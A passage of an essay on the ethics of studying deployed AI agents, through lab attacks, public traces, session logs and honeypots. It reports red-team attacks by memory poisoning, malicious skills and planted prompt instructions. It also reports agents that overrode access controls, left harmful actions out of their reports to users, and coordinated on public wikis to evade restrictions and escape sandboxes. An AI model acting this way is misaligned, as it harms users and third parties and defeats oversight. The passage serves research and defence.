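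These precautions let the researchers run tests that would have been irresponsible to run on a stranger. The twelve scenarios included emailing a passport scan to an attacker, forwarding psychiatric notes, refunding recent payments and erasing the agent's own workspace. The researchers first made each harmful request to an unaltered agent, then repeated it after planting false or malicious material in the agent's memory, the files that describe its identity and its owner, or its skills. They ran 88 cases on each of four models and averaged the results over five runs. The team counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation, and they checked for outside evidence, such as the arrival of the email.

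| Successful attacks | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered agent | 10.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 36.7% | 24.6% |
| Altered identity files | 33.1% | 63.1% | 85.4% | 75.4% | 64.3% |
| Malicious skill | 55.4% | 57.7% | 88.5% | 71.5% | 68.3% |
| False memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 89.2% | 83.3% | 74.4% |

A private installation also let the researchers compare defences, which requires repeating the same attacks on the same agent with and without protection. One defence told the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files. The share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87.0% to 5.0%. However, the agents had accepted every harmless update without this defence, and no model accepted more than 13.2% of them with it. A researcher who attacked strangers' agents could hardly have learned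 this, because those agents would all have had different memories, skills and settings.

*Framework for Real-World OpenClaw Security Evaluation* (Zhao and Cui, 2026) shows how to test an agent against a hostile web page without publishing one. Its system, ClawTrap, intercepts the traffic between the researchers' own agent and the web and rewrites pages so that only that agent receives the false version. If the researcher in the earlier flight-booking example had used this method, the experiment could not have made a stranger lose a cheap fare.

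In one demonstration, Zhao and Cui asked agents what was on the BBC's website and gave them a forged page. An agent running on GPT-5-mini summarised the false headlines as news, while one running on GPT-5.4 reported that this was not the normal BBC homepage and that something might be rewriting the traffic. In the other demonstration, they laid a fake security warning over the real Google page. Both demonstrations are only examples, and Zhao and Cui leave measuring success rates to future work.

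ClawTrap ran in containers, which are closed-off software environments, on a private network with invented credentials. The isolation was incomplete because, when the researchers had not prepared a forged page, the system passed the agent's request to the real website and altered the reply. Loading Google's homepage harms nobody, but an agent with an open connection can do much more than load the page it was asked to load.

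### Harmless tasks on an open network

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when ordinary errors, rather than attacks, keep them from finishing a task. They assigned everyday tasks, such as summarising a file or analysing data at a web address, and simulated the errors. For example, the file was missing, the agent lacked permission to read it, or the website returned a "not found" message.

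Of 2,000 runs with a simulated error, 1,297 (about 65%) included at least one action graded as medium or high in severity. Agents got around access controls, searched through unrelated files and collected people's contact details. They left about half of these actions out of their final reports to the user. Under the same grading, 406 successful runs without errors contained only three questionable actions, two of them minor, so the errors seem to have triggered the behaviour. Larger and newer OpenAI models were no safer overall, and five of the thirteen kinds of behaviour became steadily more common as the models became more capable.

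The 65% figure depends on what counts as unsafe. The categories include advising a user to loosen a file's permissions, which is risky but may do no damage. A language model graded the runs and agreed with human experts on 96.5% of the labels in one sample. A second model agreed with the first 82% of the time about whether a run contained any unsafe behaviour.

In a trial run of the experiment, Jha and colleagues asked an agent to read a text file that did not exist on a researcher's website. The agent guessed at other addresses on the site, queried search engines until one temporarily blocked it, and found the researcher's account on GitHub, where programmers share code. It then downloaded and read every text file there. One contained a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for instructions on making a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account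 the agent was using, and a report went to the billing contact. The matter escalated to the university administration and campus security.

Nobody had asked the agent to do anything dangerous, and the error was simulated, but most of the internet it could access was real. Jha and colleagues removed the website involved from the study. For the main experiment, they randomly picked ten authors from a conference and served copies of their homepages from inside the test environment, so that the agents would not flood the originals with requests. They also supplied an email tool that only simulated sending messages. This precaution was valuable because, in the runs with GPT-5, they counted 192 instances of agents contacting outsiders without authorisation or preparing to do so.

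The agents could still access the rest of the internet. Peer reviewers later prompted the team to audit the outgoing connections in the runs where agents had misbehaved. The agents had mostly visited GitHub, Bing and the Internet Archive, and the audit found no unauthorised contact with third parties. That is reassuring, but an audit after the experiment could not have prevented such contact.

The ten researchers were third parties too, because agents searched for them on the live web and gathered information about them. Jha and colleagues explain that they could not afford to host a copy of the internet and did not want to fill public sites with fake profiles. They removed identifying information from their logs before publication, but their ethics statement does not mention asking the ten for permission. The usual argument that consent is impracticable does not apply here, because there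 were only ten people to ask, all had websites, and their knowing about the study would not have changed what the agents did. The team's released code is better designed, since it uses the team's own websites as targets and blocks outgoing connections by default.

A private test therefore stays private only if its network is isolated. The consequences can be much worse than in this case. In some companies' evaluations, agents reached the systems of real organisations. Researchers can block every connection that the test does not need and replace services such as email with imitations. They should also keep real passwords and keys off the test machine. In one of Jha and colleagues' runs, an agent that could not open a file printed the machine's settings, including the team's own OpenAI key.

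The connection to the company that runs the agent's model usually has to stay open, because the agent sends the company what it reads. Researchers whose test material might look alarming should warn the company beforehand.

### From a laboratory failure to a rate among users

These experiments show that a failure can happen, and often how it happens. Shapira and colleagues say they were not trying to estimate failure rates, since a single example is enough to prove that a system is vulnerable. A single example is often enough for a provider to act on, too. A company that learns its agent will accept an impostor as its owner can start on a fix without knowing how many customers this has happened to.

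Anyone deciding whether to warn users, withdraw a product or regulate it needs to know how common the harm is. Laboratory failure rates can't be used to estimate this, because they depend so heavily on what the researchers chose to test. In *ShellBench* (2026), which covers everyday tasks, about 17% of 84,600 attempts failed at least one safety criterion, including some in which the agent apparently delivered nothing. In *SABER* (2026), which tests coding agents in project folders, 64.6% of runs ended in harm, and the rate was 68.3% in a group of tests with no attacker. Neither set of tasks is a representative sample of what people ask their agents to do.

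The chance that an attack harms an ordinary user is roughly the product of three quantities:

1. the chance that the attack reaches the user's agent;
2. the chance that the agent then attempts the harmful action;
3. the chance that the user does not stop it.

Laboratory tests mainly measure how often a malicious skill succeeds once installed, rather than how often users install it. Wang and colleagues installed the malicious skills themselves, so the installation rate in their experiment was 100%. The average success rate after installation was 68.3%. At that rate, a skill installed by one user in ten would harm about 7 users in every 100 if nobody intervened. If one in 10,000 installed it, it would harm about 7 in 100,000 if nobody intervened, or about 7 in a million if nine out of ten of those who installed it did. O'Reilly's marketplace test had ethical problems, but it produced evidence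 about installation because real developers chose to download his skill.

The third quantity depends on users' habits. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as unsuccessful whenever the agent asked for confirmation. If O'Reilly is right that people soon click "Allow" without reading, many of those attacks would succeed outside the laboratory, and the published rates are too low. Other experimental choices probably make laboratory rates too high. Shapira and colleagues removed restrictions on their agents and let many people talk to them, against OpenClaw's security advice. Jha and colleagues gave some of their agents full access to the machine and argued that many users do the same. They may be right, but their experiment could not test this. A stranger's agent may also have months of memories and an unusual mix of skills. Wang and colleagues leave studies that follow users over time to future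 work.

Volunteers can fill part of this gap. Researchers could recruit ordinary users instead of AI specialists, connect their agents to test accounts and see which warnings the users read. But people may read more carefully than usual when they know they are being watched, and volunteers may be more cautious or more adventurous than other users. Limiting the agents' permissions makes such a study safer but removes some of the settings that the researchers want to learn about.

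Providers may already have much of the missing information, since many can see how customers use their products, but they publish little. Of the 30 deployed agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about third-party testing. Outsiders can partly make up for this by testing the products on their own machines, though such tests don't show how other people use them.

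The strongest argument for live studies is that without some contact with real use, nobody outside the providers can say how often agents harm the people who rely on them. Researchers who rely on laboratory tests may focus on spectacular failures that rarely happen and miss duller ones that happen every day. However, the missing information is mostly about exposure and habits. Download counts, public records of what agents have done and logs that users agree to share can supply some of it, so a researcher who wants to attack strangers' agents still has to show that these sources would not be enough.

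## Observing agents through public traces and session logs

Agents leave public records of what they do, such as edits to a wiki, and private ones in the logs of the companies that run the models. Reading these records doesn't alter what an agent does, so observation is the least intrusive way to study deployed agents. Researchers can still hurt people through what they copy or publish, or by not reporting harm they could have stopped.

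### The wiki study of September 2026

In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen then searched the web for traces of other agents. On 4 September they published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. They had found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, most of them on DSEWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers. The agents were supposed to be looking things up on the web, but they used the wiki to share answers and advice on getting around their restrictions.

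*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) quotes the search method from the study's appendix. The researchers began by asking Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, what categories of software an agent with limited web access might still be able to change. The output included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. They used a script to explore each category further, and when they asked for well-known examples, Kimi's output included the wiki software that proved relevant to the study.

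It was harder to establish whose agents these were. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the researchers traced 98.5% of the suspected DSEWiki edits to addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service with many customers. It says they also found related traffic from the service that fetches web pages for ChatGPT, though ordinary users can trigger that service too. Finally, they found visits from addresses associated with OpenAI, after which the agents' activity stopped abruptly.

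Each of these facts has another possible explanation, but together they made a good case. The researchers acknowledged that they could see only the agents' posts, not their reasoning, so they called the link to OpenAI an educated guess, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

Since programs wrote the posts, the usual concern about authors' privacy hardly applies. The greater concern is for the wiki's volunteers. A moderator noticed the spam on 2 June and began removing it. Two weeks later the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, and they responded to the deletion of their pages by making backup copies. The researchers caused none of this, because they began looking only after the agents had stopped.

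The researchers did affect the moderator's work in one way, by reconstructing deleted pages and hosting the copies themselves. They had strong reasons to do so. The pages were evidence of a serious failure at a large company, and readers could not otherwise have checked the study's claims. The moderator had apparently deleted them as spam, not to protect a secret, and hosting the copies elsewhere spared a small volunteer site a surge of curious visitors. But a moderator's decision to remove something deserves some respect, and the pages contained methods for evading restrictions. The researchers could have asked permission from the wiki's operators, who were easy to identify. This would have been gatekeeper permission, but here the gatekeeper had also borne most of the burden.

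Researchers who publish such an archive need to remove sensitive material before the first release. Von Arx and colleagues offered their data for download, and within hours Willison had converted it into a searchable database and published that too. If the first version of a dataset contains someone's password, correcting the original will not remove the password from other people's copies.

### The volunteers' search and Wikimedia's investigation

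The study prompted others to look for more agent activity. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases that the wiki agents had used. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that soon said it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Most of the finds were small, many had not been independently confirmed, and the volunteers could not connect most of the sites to any company.

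This was useful work, and the original authors added ten sites to their report. But the volunteers had no common protocol comparable to a review board's, and their methods carried risks that the first study did not. Matching names and phrases can lead volunteers to mistake a person for an agent, particularly once the phrases are public and anyone can imitate them. One of the sites was a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built for a class. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents had made close to 30 edits there. A wiki like that may contain pupils' names and work. Calling it "a class wiki" instead of naming it would teach readers nearly as much about agents without sending strangers to the site.

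The volunteers also came across other people's API keys, which are passcodes that let software use an online account. Kenneth DeGraff found that agents had collected such keys and used them to query a US crime statistics service. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed some of these queries, including one user's key. The user had no part in the study and presumably did not know about the leak. Copying that page into a research archive would have preserved the key even after the university removed it.

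On 23 September, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) published a more formal study, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. They examined about 30,000 scans on a web security service that potentially came from agents. They separated higher-confidence evidence from moderate-confidence evidence, and attributed only some of the activity to the agents already linked to OpenAI. These confidence labels make it harder for a reader to turn a possible case into an accusation.

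The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had a better view of its own sites than any outsider. Its investigation, published on 5 October, found three kinds of activity by agents that it believed OpenAI operated:

- They edited wikis without the approval that Wikipedia requires for bots. Almost all the edits were tests in areas set aside for practice, but a few changed the settings of a citation tool and may have been malicious.
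- They tried without success to compromise a note-taking tool that the foundation hosts. Some also kept notes there about their tasks.
- They made millions of automated requests, which "may have contributed" to a partial outage of a data service in May.

The Wikimedia Foundation found no sign that the agents had coordinated on its sites or compromised its systems (Greig, *Wikimedia Foundation*, 2026). Outsiders could have found the edits, but the failed attempts and most of the traffic would appear only in the foundation's own records. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Foundation Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the foundation published a list of the edits and used only the word "believe" when attributing them. It also reported its findings even though they were largely reassuring, which many organisations would not have done. Without such reports, the public record would consist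 mostly of the worst cases.

A site's operator is well placed to investigate because it already has a legitimate reason to read its logs. But even with security staff, the foundation found the effort its investigation took worrying. The owner of a hobby wiki or a class website probably can't do the same, so outside researchers are most likely to be the first to discover a problem on the least protected sites.

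### Reddit posts and planted instructions

Researchers have also studied what people post publicly about their agents. One study collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments about OpenClaw, the assistant described earlier. Such posts can reveal failures that researchers did not think to test in the laboratory, and collecting them requires no contact with anyone's agent. Researchers cannot calculate a failure rate from them, because people who lose their files are more likely to post than people whose agent books a train without trouble.

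People write most of the public forum posts that these studies collect. Because anyone can read the posts, they are usually not private information under the Common Rule, and a study that only collects them may legally have no human subjects. Users may still object. In *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics*, Fiesler and Proferes (2018) surveyed 268 Twitter users. Few had known that researchers used public tweets, and most thought researchers should not do so without permission. Their answers depended on details such as whether the researchers quoted a tweet or analysed it among many others.

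The scale of the Reddit study helps protect people, provided it reports totals. Quoting posts is riskier, because removing the username does little if a search engine can find the sentence. If someone admits under a pseudonym that an agent sent confidential files to the wrong client, for example, the client or an employer may recognise them. Researchers can paraphrase, check that searching for the paraphrase doesn't lead back to the post, and leave out posts their authors have since deleted.

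*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* collects 15,300 prompt injection strings from public web pages and publishes them without the pages' addresses. Leaving out the addresses makes it harder for readers to send an agent to a hostile page, by accident or on purpose. It also protects site owners, who may not know that someone has added hidden text to their pages.

When the addresses are omitted, other researchers cannot check the context of a string or find out whether it is still online. The protection is also incomplete, since a search for a distinctive string may turn up the page. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the strings and give the addresses only to researchers who explain why they need them. Whoever holds the addresses can still notify the site owners, even if the public file omits them.

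### Scans that count exposed agents

Some users install an agent in a way that leaves its control panel reachable from the internet. Researchers can find these panels by scanning, which means contacting many addresses and recording the replies. Censys, a company that scans the internet continuously, counted more than 21,000 exposed OpenClaw installations at the end of January 2026. Researchers can use figures like this to fill in part of the missing information about exposure and to persuade developers to choose safer default settings.

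An exposed panel is not necessarily an open one, because it may ask for a password. The temptation is to find out by going further in. A scan can go through four stages:

1. The researcher searches a database that a company such as Censys has already compiled, and sends nothing to the installations.
2. The researcher connects to an address and records what it returns to any visitor, such as the name and version of the software and whether a login page appears.
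3. The researcher finds a panel without a password and looks through its settings, files or conversations.
4. The researcher enters a default password, uses a key found in the panel or gives the agent a command.

To count agents, a researcher needs to know only what software is running and whether it asks for a password. Opening the conversations means reading a stranger's private messages, which requires permission even if nothing technical prevents it. Trying a password is unauthorised access in most legal systems. So is testing a key that someone left in public, because it means using another person's account.

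The law is less clear about open panels. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer "without authorization". In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court thought that collecting publicly available pages probably did not violate the act. But in 2012 a jury convicted Andrew Auernheimer over the collection of about 114,000 email addresses from an AT&T server that required no password. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, so the court did not decide whether the access was lawful. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the act, but that policy does not bind private plaintiffs or other countries.

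Even a scan that stays within these limits imposes on the people whose machines it contacts. *ZMap* (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013), which introduced a widely used scanning tool, recommends that researchers scan no more than they need to, explain the scan on a web page at the address it comes from, and stop contacting anyone who objects. Researchers scanning for agents should also publish only totals and keep the list of addresses private, because attackers could use a list of open panels to choose targets.

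### How a provider studies real sessions

Public traces show what agents did in the open. Most of what they do for their users appears only in session logs, which record the user's requests, the model's replies and the result of each action. Providers hold enormous numbers of these. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) described in *Clio* how a company can analyse them without having its staff read the conversations. They demonstrated the system on a million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. It works in six steps:

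1. The system takes a sample of conversations that the company already holds.
2. A language model reads each one and notes certain features, such as what the user wanted. It has instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
3. Software groups the notes by similarity of meaning.
4. A model writes a title and a short description for each group, again without private details.
5. The system discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, which is the aggregation threshold.
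6. A model checks the remaining descriptions for anything that might identify someone, and analysts see what passes.

With a threshold of 50 accounts, a group of 400 people who asked for help with invoices would appear in the results, but one doctor's questions about a patient would not. The threshold counts accounts, not the people discussed in the conversations, so if 60 employees asked about the same colleague's dismissal, the group would pass even though it concerned one person. The final check is meant to catch such cases, but it depends on a model's judgment.

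Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on thousands of invented conversations whose topics they knew. It reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. The system's privacy protection has no mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy would provide one by limiting how much the published results can change when one person's data are added or removed. Google researchers built a system with this guarantee, *Urania* (2025), but such guarantees require adding randomness or suppressing small groups, which makes rare behaviour harder to see.

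That is a serious limitation for studying failures. An error that wiped three customers' files would fall below almost any threshold, even though those customers would consider it the most important event in the dataset. For safety work, Anthropic can use a different configuration that lets authorised staff trace a group back to accounts. Whether an analysis protects privacy therefore depends on the company's configuration as well as the method.

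Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) applied this approach to agents, and its findings are directly relevant to whether users stop an agent before it does harm. New users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it act without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. This gives some support to O'Reilly's remark that people stop reading permission requests, but it also suggests that some of them supervise the agent in a different way instead of approving each action.

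Anthropic also analysed single actions by agents that its customers had built. Claude classified 0.8% of the actions, or 8,000 in every million, as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The analysts could not follow these agents through whole sessions. The privacy rules that protect users also prevented the analysts from reading the underlying data to check Claude's labels, which makes the results harder to verify.

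Outside researchers face a larger obstacle, because the provider decides which questions to ask and which answers to publish. An outside group could submit questions for the provider to run on its logs, or inspect the method under supervision, without receiving any logs itself. Neither arrangement would make the group fully independent. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that groups investigating OpenAI have access entirely at the company's discretion and want to stay on good terms with it.

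### Why an agent's log reveals more than a chat

People already disclose a lot to chatbots. *WildChat* (2024) is a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access. Mireshghallah and colleagues examined such conversations in *Trust No Bot* (2024) and found personal information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests, where people might not think to look for it.

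An agent's session log can expose more than a chat log because the agent fetches material itself, while a chat user chooses what to paste. Suppose a woman wants to reschedule a dinner with her brother. If she asks a chatbot for help, the log might contain his name and the date. If she asks an agent to do it, the agent may search her inbox, and the log may then contain a month of her brother's emails, including one about his divorce. It may also record her calendar, the names of her files and the credentials the agent used to send the reply. She may never have seen the log, in which case her agreement to share "my session" is poorly informed, and her brother has not agreed at all.

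Removing identifiers from this material is difficult. Software can find most email addresses and card numbers by their format, but it may miss a sentence that only one family would recognise. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters at *The New York Times* soon identified a widow in Georgia from her searches. AI has made this kind of matching cheaper. Bot Mutiny reported that a Princeton researcher recently used a $20 AI coding agent and public records to recover the order in which 1.52 million secret ballots were cast in Georgia.

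Credentials need different treatment from names because anyone who finds a working key can use it at once, whereas an overlooked name could embarrass someone. Even if researchers replace the keys in the published copy, they still hold the originals, so users should cancel any key that appears in a log they donate. A better method is to filter the log on the user's own machine and let the user inspect the result before sending it.

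### Employees' sessions and the freedom to refuse

RealClawBench, a benchmark built from employees' sessions, draws on a smaller group of users. Real work makes better test material than tasks researchers invent, and a company can easily explain a project to its staff and ask for their consent.

Employees asked for consent may not feel free to refuse, because they may worry that declining will look uncooperative even if no manager intends any pressure. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on EU privacy law, considers it unlikely that employees can respond freely when their employer asks for consent. In its 2020 guidelines, it concluded that consent should not be the legal basis for most data processing at work. The Common Rule also requires researchers to seek consent only in circumstances that minimise the possibility of coercion or undue influence.

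The employer may own the accounts and files and have every right to let researchers use them. But researchers with this gatekeeper permission still don't know whether an employee wants colleagues to read how long a simple task took or which messages the agent found while looking for a spreadsheet.

Employees could refuse more easily if someone outside their line of management recruited them and their managers never learned who declined. Participants could use a separate work account for the study and delete sessions before anyone else saw them. The researchers could then rewrite each remaining session as a task that keeps only its structure, with invented people and documents. This loses some realism, but a benchmark rarely needs customers' real names. The results would still describe only employees of one kind of company, who may handle agents more skilfully than most users.

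### What terms of service and privacy law allow

Providers usually rely on their terms of service, a contract between the company and the account holder, when they analyse logs. A clause that permits the use of data to improve a service may cover a search for bugs, and perhaps a study of how often an agent fails. It is much less likely to cover giving full transcripts to a university or publishing them. The account holder's acceptance of the terms also does not show that other people in the logs, such as someone whose email the agent opened, agree to any of these uses.

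Accepting terms of service is a weak form of consent because so few people read them. The best-known dispute concerned an experiment in which Facebook altered the emotional content of 689,003 users' news feeds in 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) said that agreement to Facebook's data use policy constituted informed consent. The journal that published their paper later expressed concern that the data collection might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out. Log analysis is milder because it doesn't change anyone's experience, but accepting terms is just as weak a form of consent to it.

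Companies can also ask users directly for permission to use their sessions. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products, including Claude Code, whether it could train on their sessions. If users allow this, it keeps their data for up to five years. The switch was set to yes by default. Even a clearer choice to allow training would not be consent to a separate study.

Privacy law allows more research than a strict rule of consent would. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who handles information about an identifiable person to have a legal basis, and consent is only one of the options. A company may rely on its legitimate interests if the person's interests do not outweigh them. The regulation also treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose the data was first collected for, as long as the researchers apply safeguards such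 as replacing names with codes. Scientific research under the regulation can include privately funded work.

The brother's email about his divorce might also mention his depression. A university that receives the log is handling his personal data as well as his sister's. Health information has extra protection, so the university needs a further justification, which national research law may provide. It must normally tell him it has the data, but if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, it may publish a general notice instead. The study could therefore be lawful even if he never hears of it, although someone would have to document the reasons and safeguards.

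Data in which names have been replaced with codes is still covered by the GDPR for whoever keeps the key. In a 2025 case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. The ruling could make it easier to share logs with outside researchers, but it helps less with agent logs than with tables of numbers because the text of the logs often identifies people.

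The United States has no general federal privacy statute. Regulators can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises, and some states give people further rights. The Common Rule exempts some research on existing records if researchers record the information so that subjects cannot readily be identified. A review board might apply this exemption to agent logs after a program has removed the names. It should first ask someone to try to identify a few people in the cleaned logs.

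### When an observer sees harm under way

Observers sometimes see harm that they could help prevent. A volunteer may find a stranger's working access key in a public log, or an analyst may notice an agent deleting a customer's files. A researcher may be reluctant to intervene because doing so would spoil the data. The doctors in the Tuskegee study also withheld help so they could keep observing. An agent failure is rarely as serious, but protecting the data is no better a reason to withhold help.

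An observer's duty depends partly on what the observer can do. The provider runs the model and can usually stop it, so it has the strongest duty. A website operator can block an agent from its own site. An academic who reads posts from outside can seldom do more than send a warning, but a warning takes little effort and may be all the affected person needs.

When a researcher finds a stranger's agent under attack, it is safer to contact the owner or the hosting company than to switch the agent off through an open control panel. Switching it off would require access that the scanning rules forbid, and it could interrupt work that the researcher knows nothing about. If a key has leaked, the researcher can tell the person or the service that issued it, and should neither test the key nor reveal where it is while it still works.

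A provider that protects privacy by analysing only large groups of sessions cannot warn an individual customer about harm, and may not learn of it until weeks afterwards. One solution is to separate warning users from research. An automatic monitor could watch sessions as they happen and alert the user first, without passing anything to the research team. Users should know about the monitor, because it reads everything the agent reads.

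Observers also need to be able to examine what they collect. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI said it was reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended agent activity, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. A university team that accepts a year of donated logs and reads only a sample may be storing evidence of an ongoing theft without knowing it. Collecting fewer logs and promptly scanning them for live credentials and signs of an attack would be better for donors than keeping a larger archive that nobody has time to examine.

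Von Arx and colleagues did not have to choose between watching the wiki agents and stopping them, because the activity had ended before they found it. OpenAI may have had that choice. The researchers inferred from visits to the wiki that OpenAI staff had discovered the agents and shut them down, which would have been the right thing to do. Larsen told Axios that the company should also have reported the incident immediately. OpenAI could have sent the wiki's moderator a short message explaining who was filling the site with pages and whether to expect more.

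## Honeypots and bait that deployed agents come to

Researchers can put something online and record what comes to it, rather than search for traces that agents have left elsewhere. Security researchers have long done this with honeypots, the decoy systems described earlier, and they mostly agree on how to run them responsibly. But they developed their rules with attackers in mind, and many of the agents that open a web page or install a software package today are working for someone who has attacked nobody.

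### How a honeypot works

A honeypot has no legitimate users, so anyone who connects to it is probably scanning the internet or trying to break in. Its owner can record everything without having to separate attackers from customers. A low-interaction honeypot imitates only a few parts of a service, such as a login screen and some standard replies. A high-interaction honeypot is a working machine that an attacker can take over. Researchers can learn more from it about what attackers do once they are inside, but attackers can also use it to attack other people.

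*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a low-interaction honeypot that imitates AI services, including an OpenClaw installation left open to the internet. It answers every request with prewritten text and never runs a model or any code that a visitor sends. In an early deployment, three sources sent it a program for stealing cloud passwords, and the researchers captured the program without running it. However, a visitor who asks a question that requires some reasoning will discover the deception.

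### Consent and entrapment

Asking attackers for consent would drive them away from a honeypot. Sen and colleagues accept that researchers cannot notify or debrief them without undermining the study. They consider a waiver of consent justifiable when the risks are minimal, the study does not significantly violate anyone's rights and the research serves a substantial public interest. A decoy that records password guesses meets these conditions fairly easily, because the attackers lose only a little time and could have avoided the study by not trying to break into other people's computers.

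This reasoning is harder to accept when visitors may be children. *Malicious User Experience Design Research for Cybersecurity* (2018) points out that researchers cannot check a visitor's age, so they cannot exclude children or even find out whether any took part. A visitor could quite plausibly be a fifteen-year-old trying out a hacking tool. The paper proposes a more elaborate decoy but acknowledges that universities might never allow it.

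Review boards often do not examine honeypots. *Cloud Watching* (2023), a study of attacks on cloud services, did not need approval under its institutions' policies because it involved no interaction with individuals and no identifiable private information. The field has therefore relied heavily on its own norms.

The traditional objection to honeypots is entrapment, which *A Survey on Honeypot Software and Data Analysis* (2016) defines as persuading someone to commit a crime they had not previously intended to commit. The usual reply is that a decoy at an internet address persuades nobody. Visitors who try to get in already believe they lack the owner's permission. In US law, entrapment is also a defence for people whom government agents induced to commit a crime, so it rarely applies to a researcher who is not working with the police.

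The legal reply does not settle the moral objection, which grows stronger as the bait becomes more inviting. A login page with a weak password tempts only people who are already guessing passwords. But if a researcher posts a working password on a public forum and says anyone may use it, some people who try it will believe they have permission.

### Protecting bystanders and handling logs

Researchers owe more to bystanders than to attackers. An attacker could use a careless researcher's honeypot to harm a bystander, for example through an amplification attack. The attacker sends the honeypot a short request with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the honeypot sends the victim a much longer reply. The honeypots in *Cloud Watching* therefore left out services that attackers commonly abuse this way, ignored the type of message that makes forged requests easy, and kept replies short.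 The researchers also watched for signs that someone had gained control of a honeypot.

Hammouchi and Lenzini added an operating system rule that blocks outgoing connections, so an error in the honeypot software should not let an attacker reach anyone else. The honeypot in *OllamaDrama* (2026), which imitates an exposed server for language models, also starts no outgoing connections. The team got its university's permission to run the honeypot on the university network. This kind of gatekeeper permission, from the organisation whose network the experiment might put at risk, is sensible to ask for even when no review board is involved.

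Honeypot logs contain connection data, such as the visitor's address and the time of the visit, and content, which is whatever the visitor types or uploads. Content can be sensitive even when an attacker supplies it, because it may include passwords or files stolen from somebody else. Attackers often work through hijacked computers, so an address may belong to someone who knows nothing about the attack.

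For this reason, Hammouchi and Lenzini do not disclose visitors' addresses, and *OllamaDrama* replaces its visitors' addresses with pseudonyms in its published data. The choice of pseudonym matters because the older, still common address format allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. If researchers run each address through a standard scrambling formula with no secret key, anyone can scramble every possible address and look for matches.

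### Palisade's honeypot for hacking agents

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, used decoy servers to find out whether AI agents were already attacking computers on the internet. They worked at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, and set up the servers at ten addresses in several countries. The servers accepted remote logins over SSH. They made the servers easy to find through search engines that hackers use and gave some of them sensitive-sounding names, including one that suggested a government defence project.

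Most visitors to such servers are simple scripts that try the same passwords and commands everywhere. To distinguish agents from scripts, Reworr and Volkov planted instructions in the welcome message, in the output of common commands and in some files. A language model might follow an instruction to run an unusual command or answer an easy question, while a script would ignore it. If the visitor complied, the researchers used a further instruction to try to make it reveal what its operator had told it to do.

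A person could also follow the instructions, so the researchers measured how quickly each visitor responded. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, whereas people need several seconds to read and type. A visitor who followed the instructions that quickly was probably an agent.

In about three months, the servers logged 8,130,731 attempts. Eight of these, roughly one in a million, looked like the work of agents, but even those were uncertain. In one session, the visitor followed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, which suggests a person. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions, with 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. The 14 were separate attempts from only seven addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 agents.

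These figures describe the early days of such attacks and are probably too low even for that period. The method could not detect an agent that ignored the planted text, and a slow agent would have failed the timing test. Reworr and Volkov also acknowledged that they monitored only a small part of the internet.

A separate problem is that the dashboard publishes the full IP addresses of visitors it classifies as agents. Other defenders can block those addresses, but a reader cannot tell whether an address belongs to an attacker or to the owner of a hijacked machine. Palisade could have published only the visitors' countries and sent the addresses privately to the companies that host them.

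### Identifying agents in 2026

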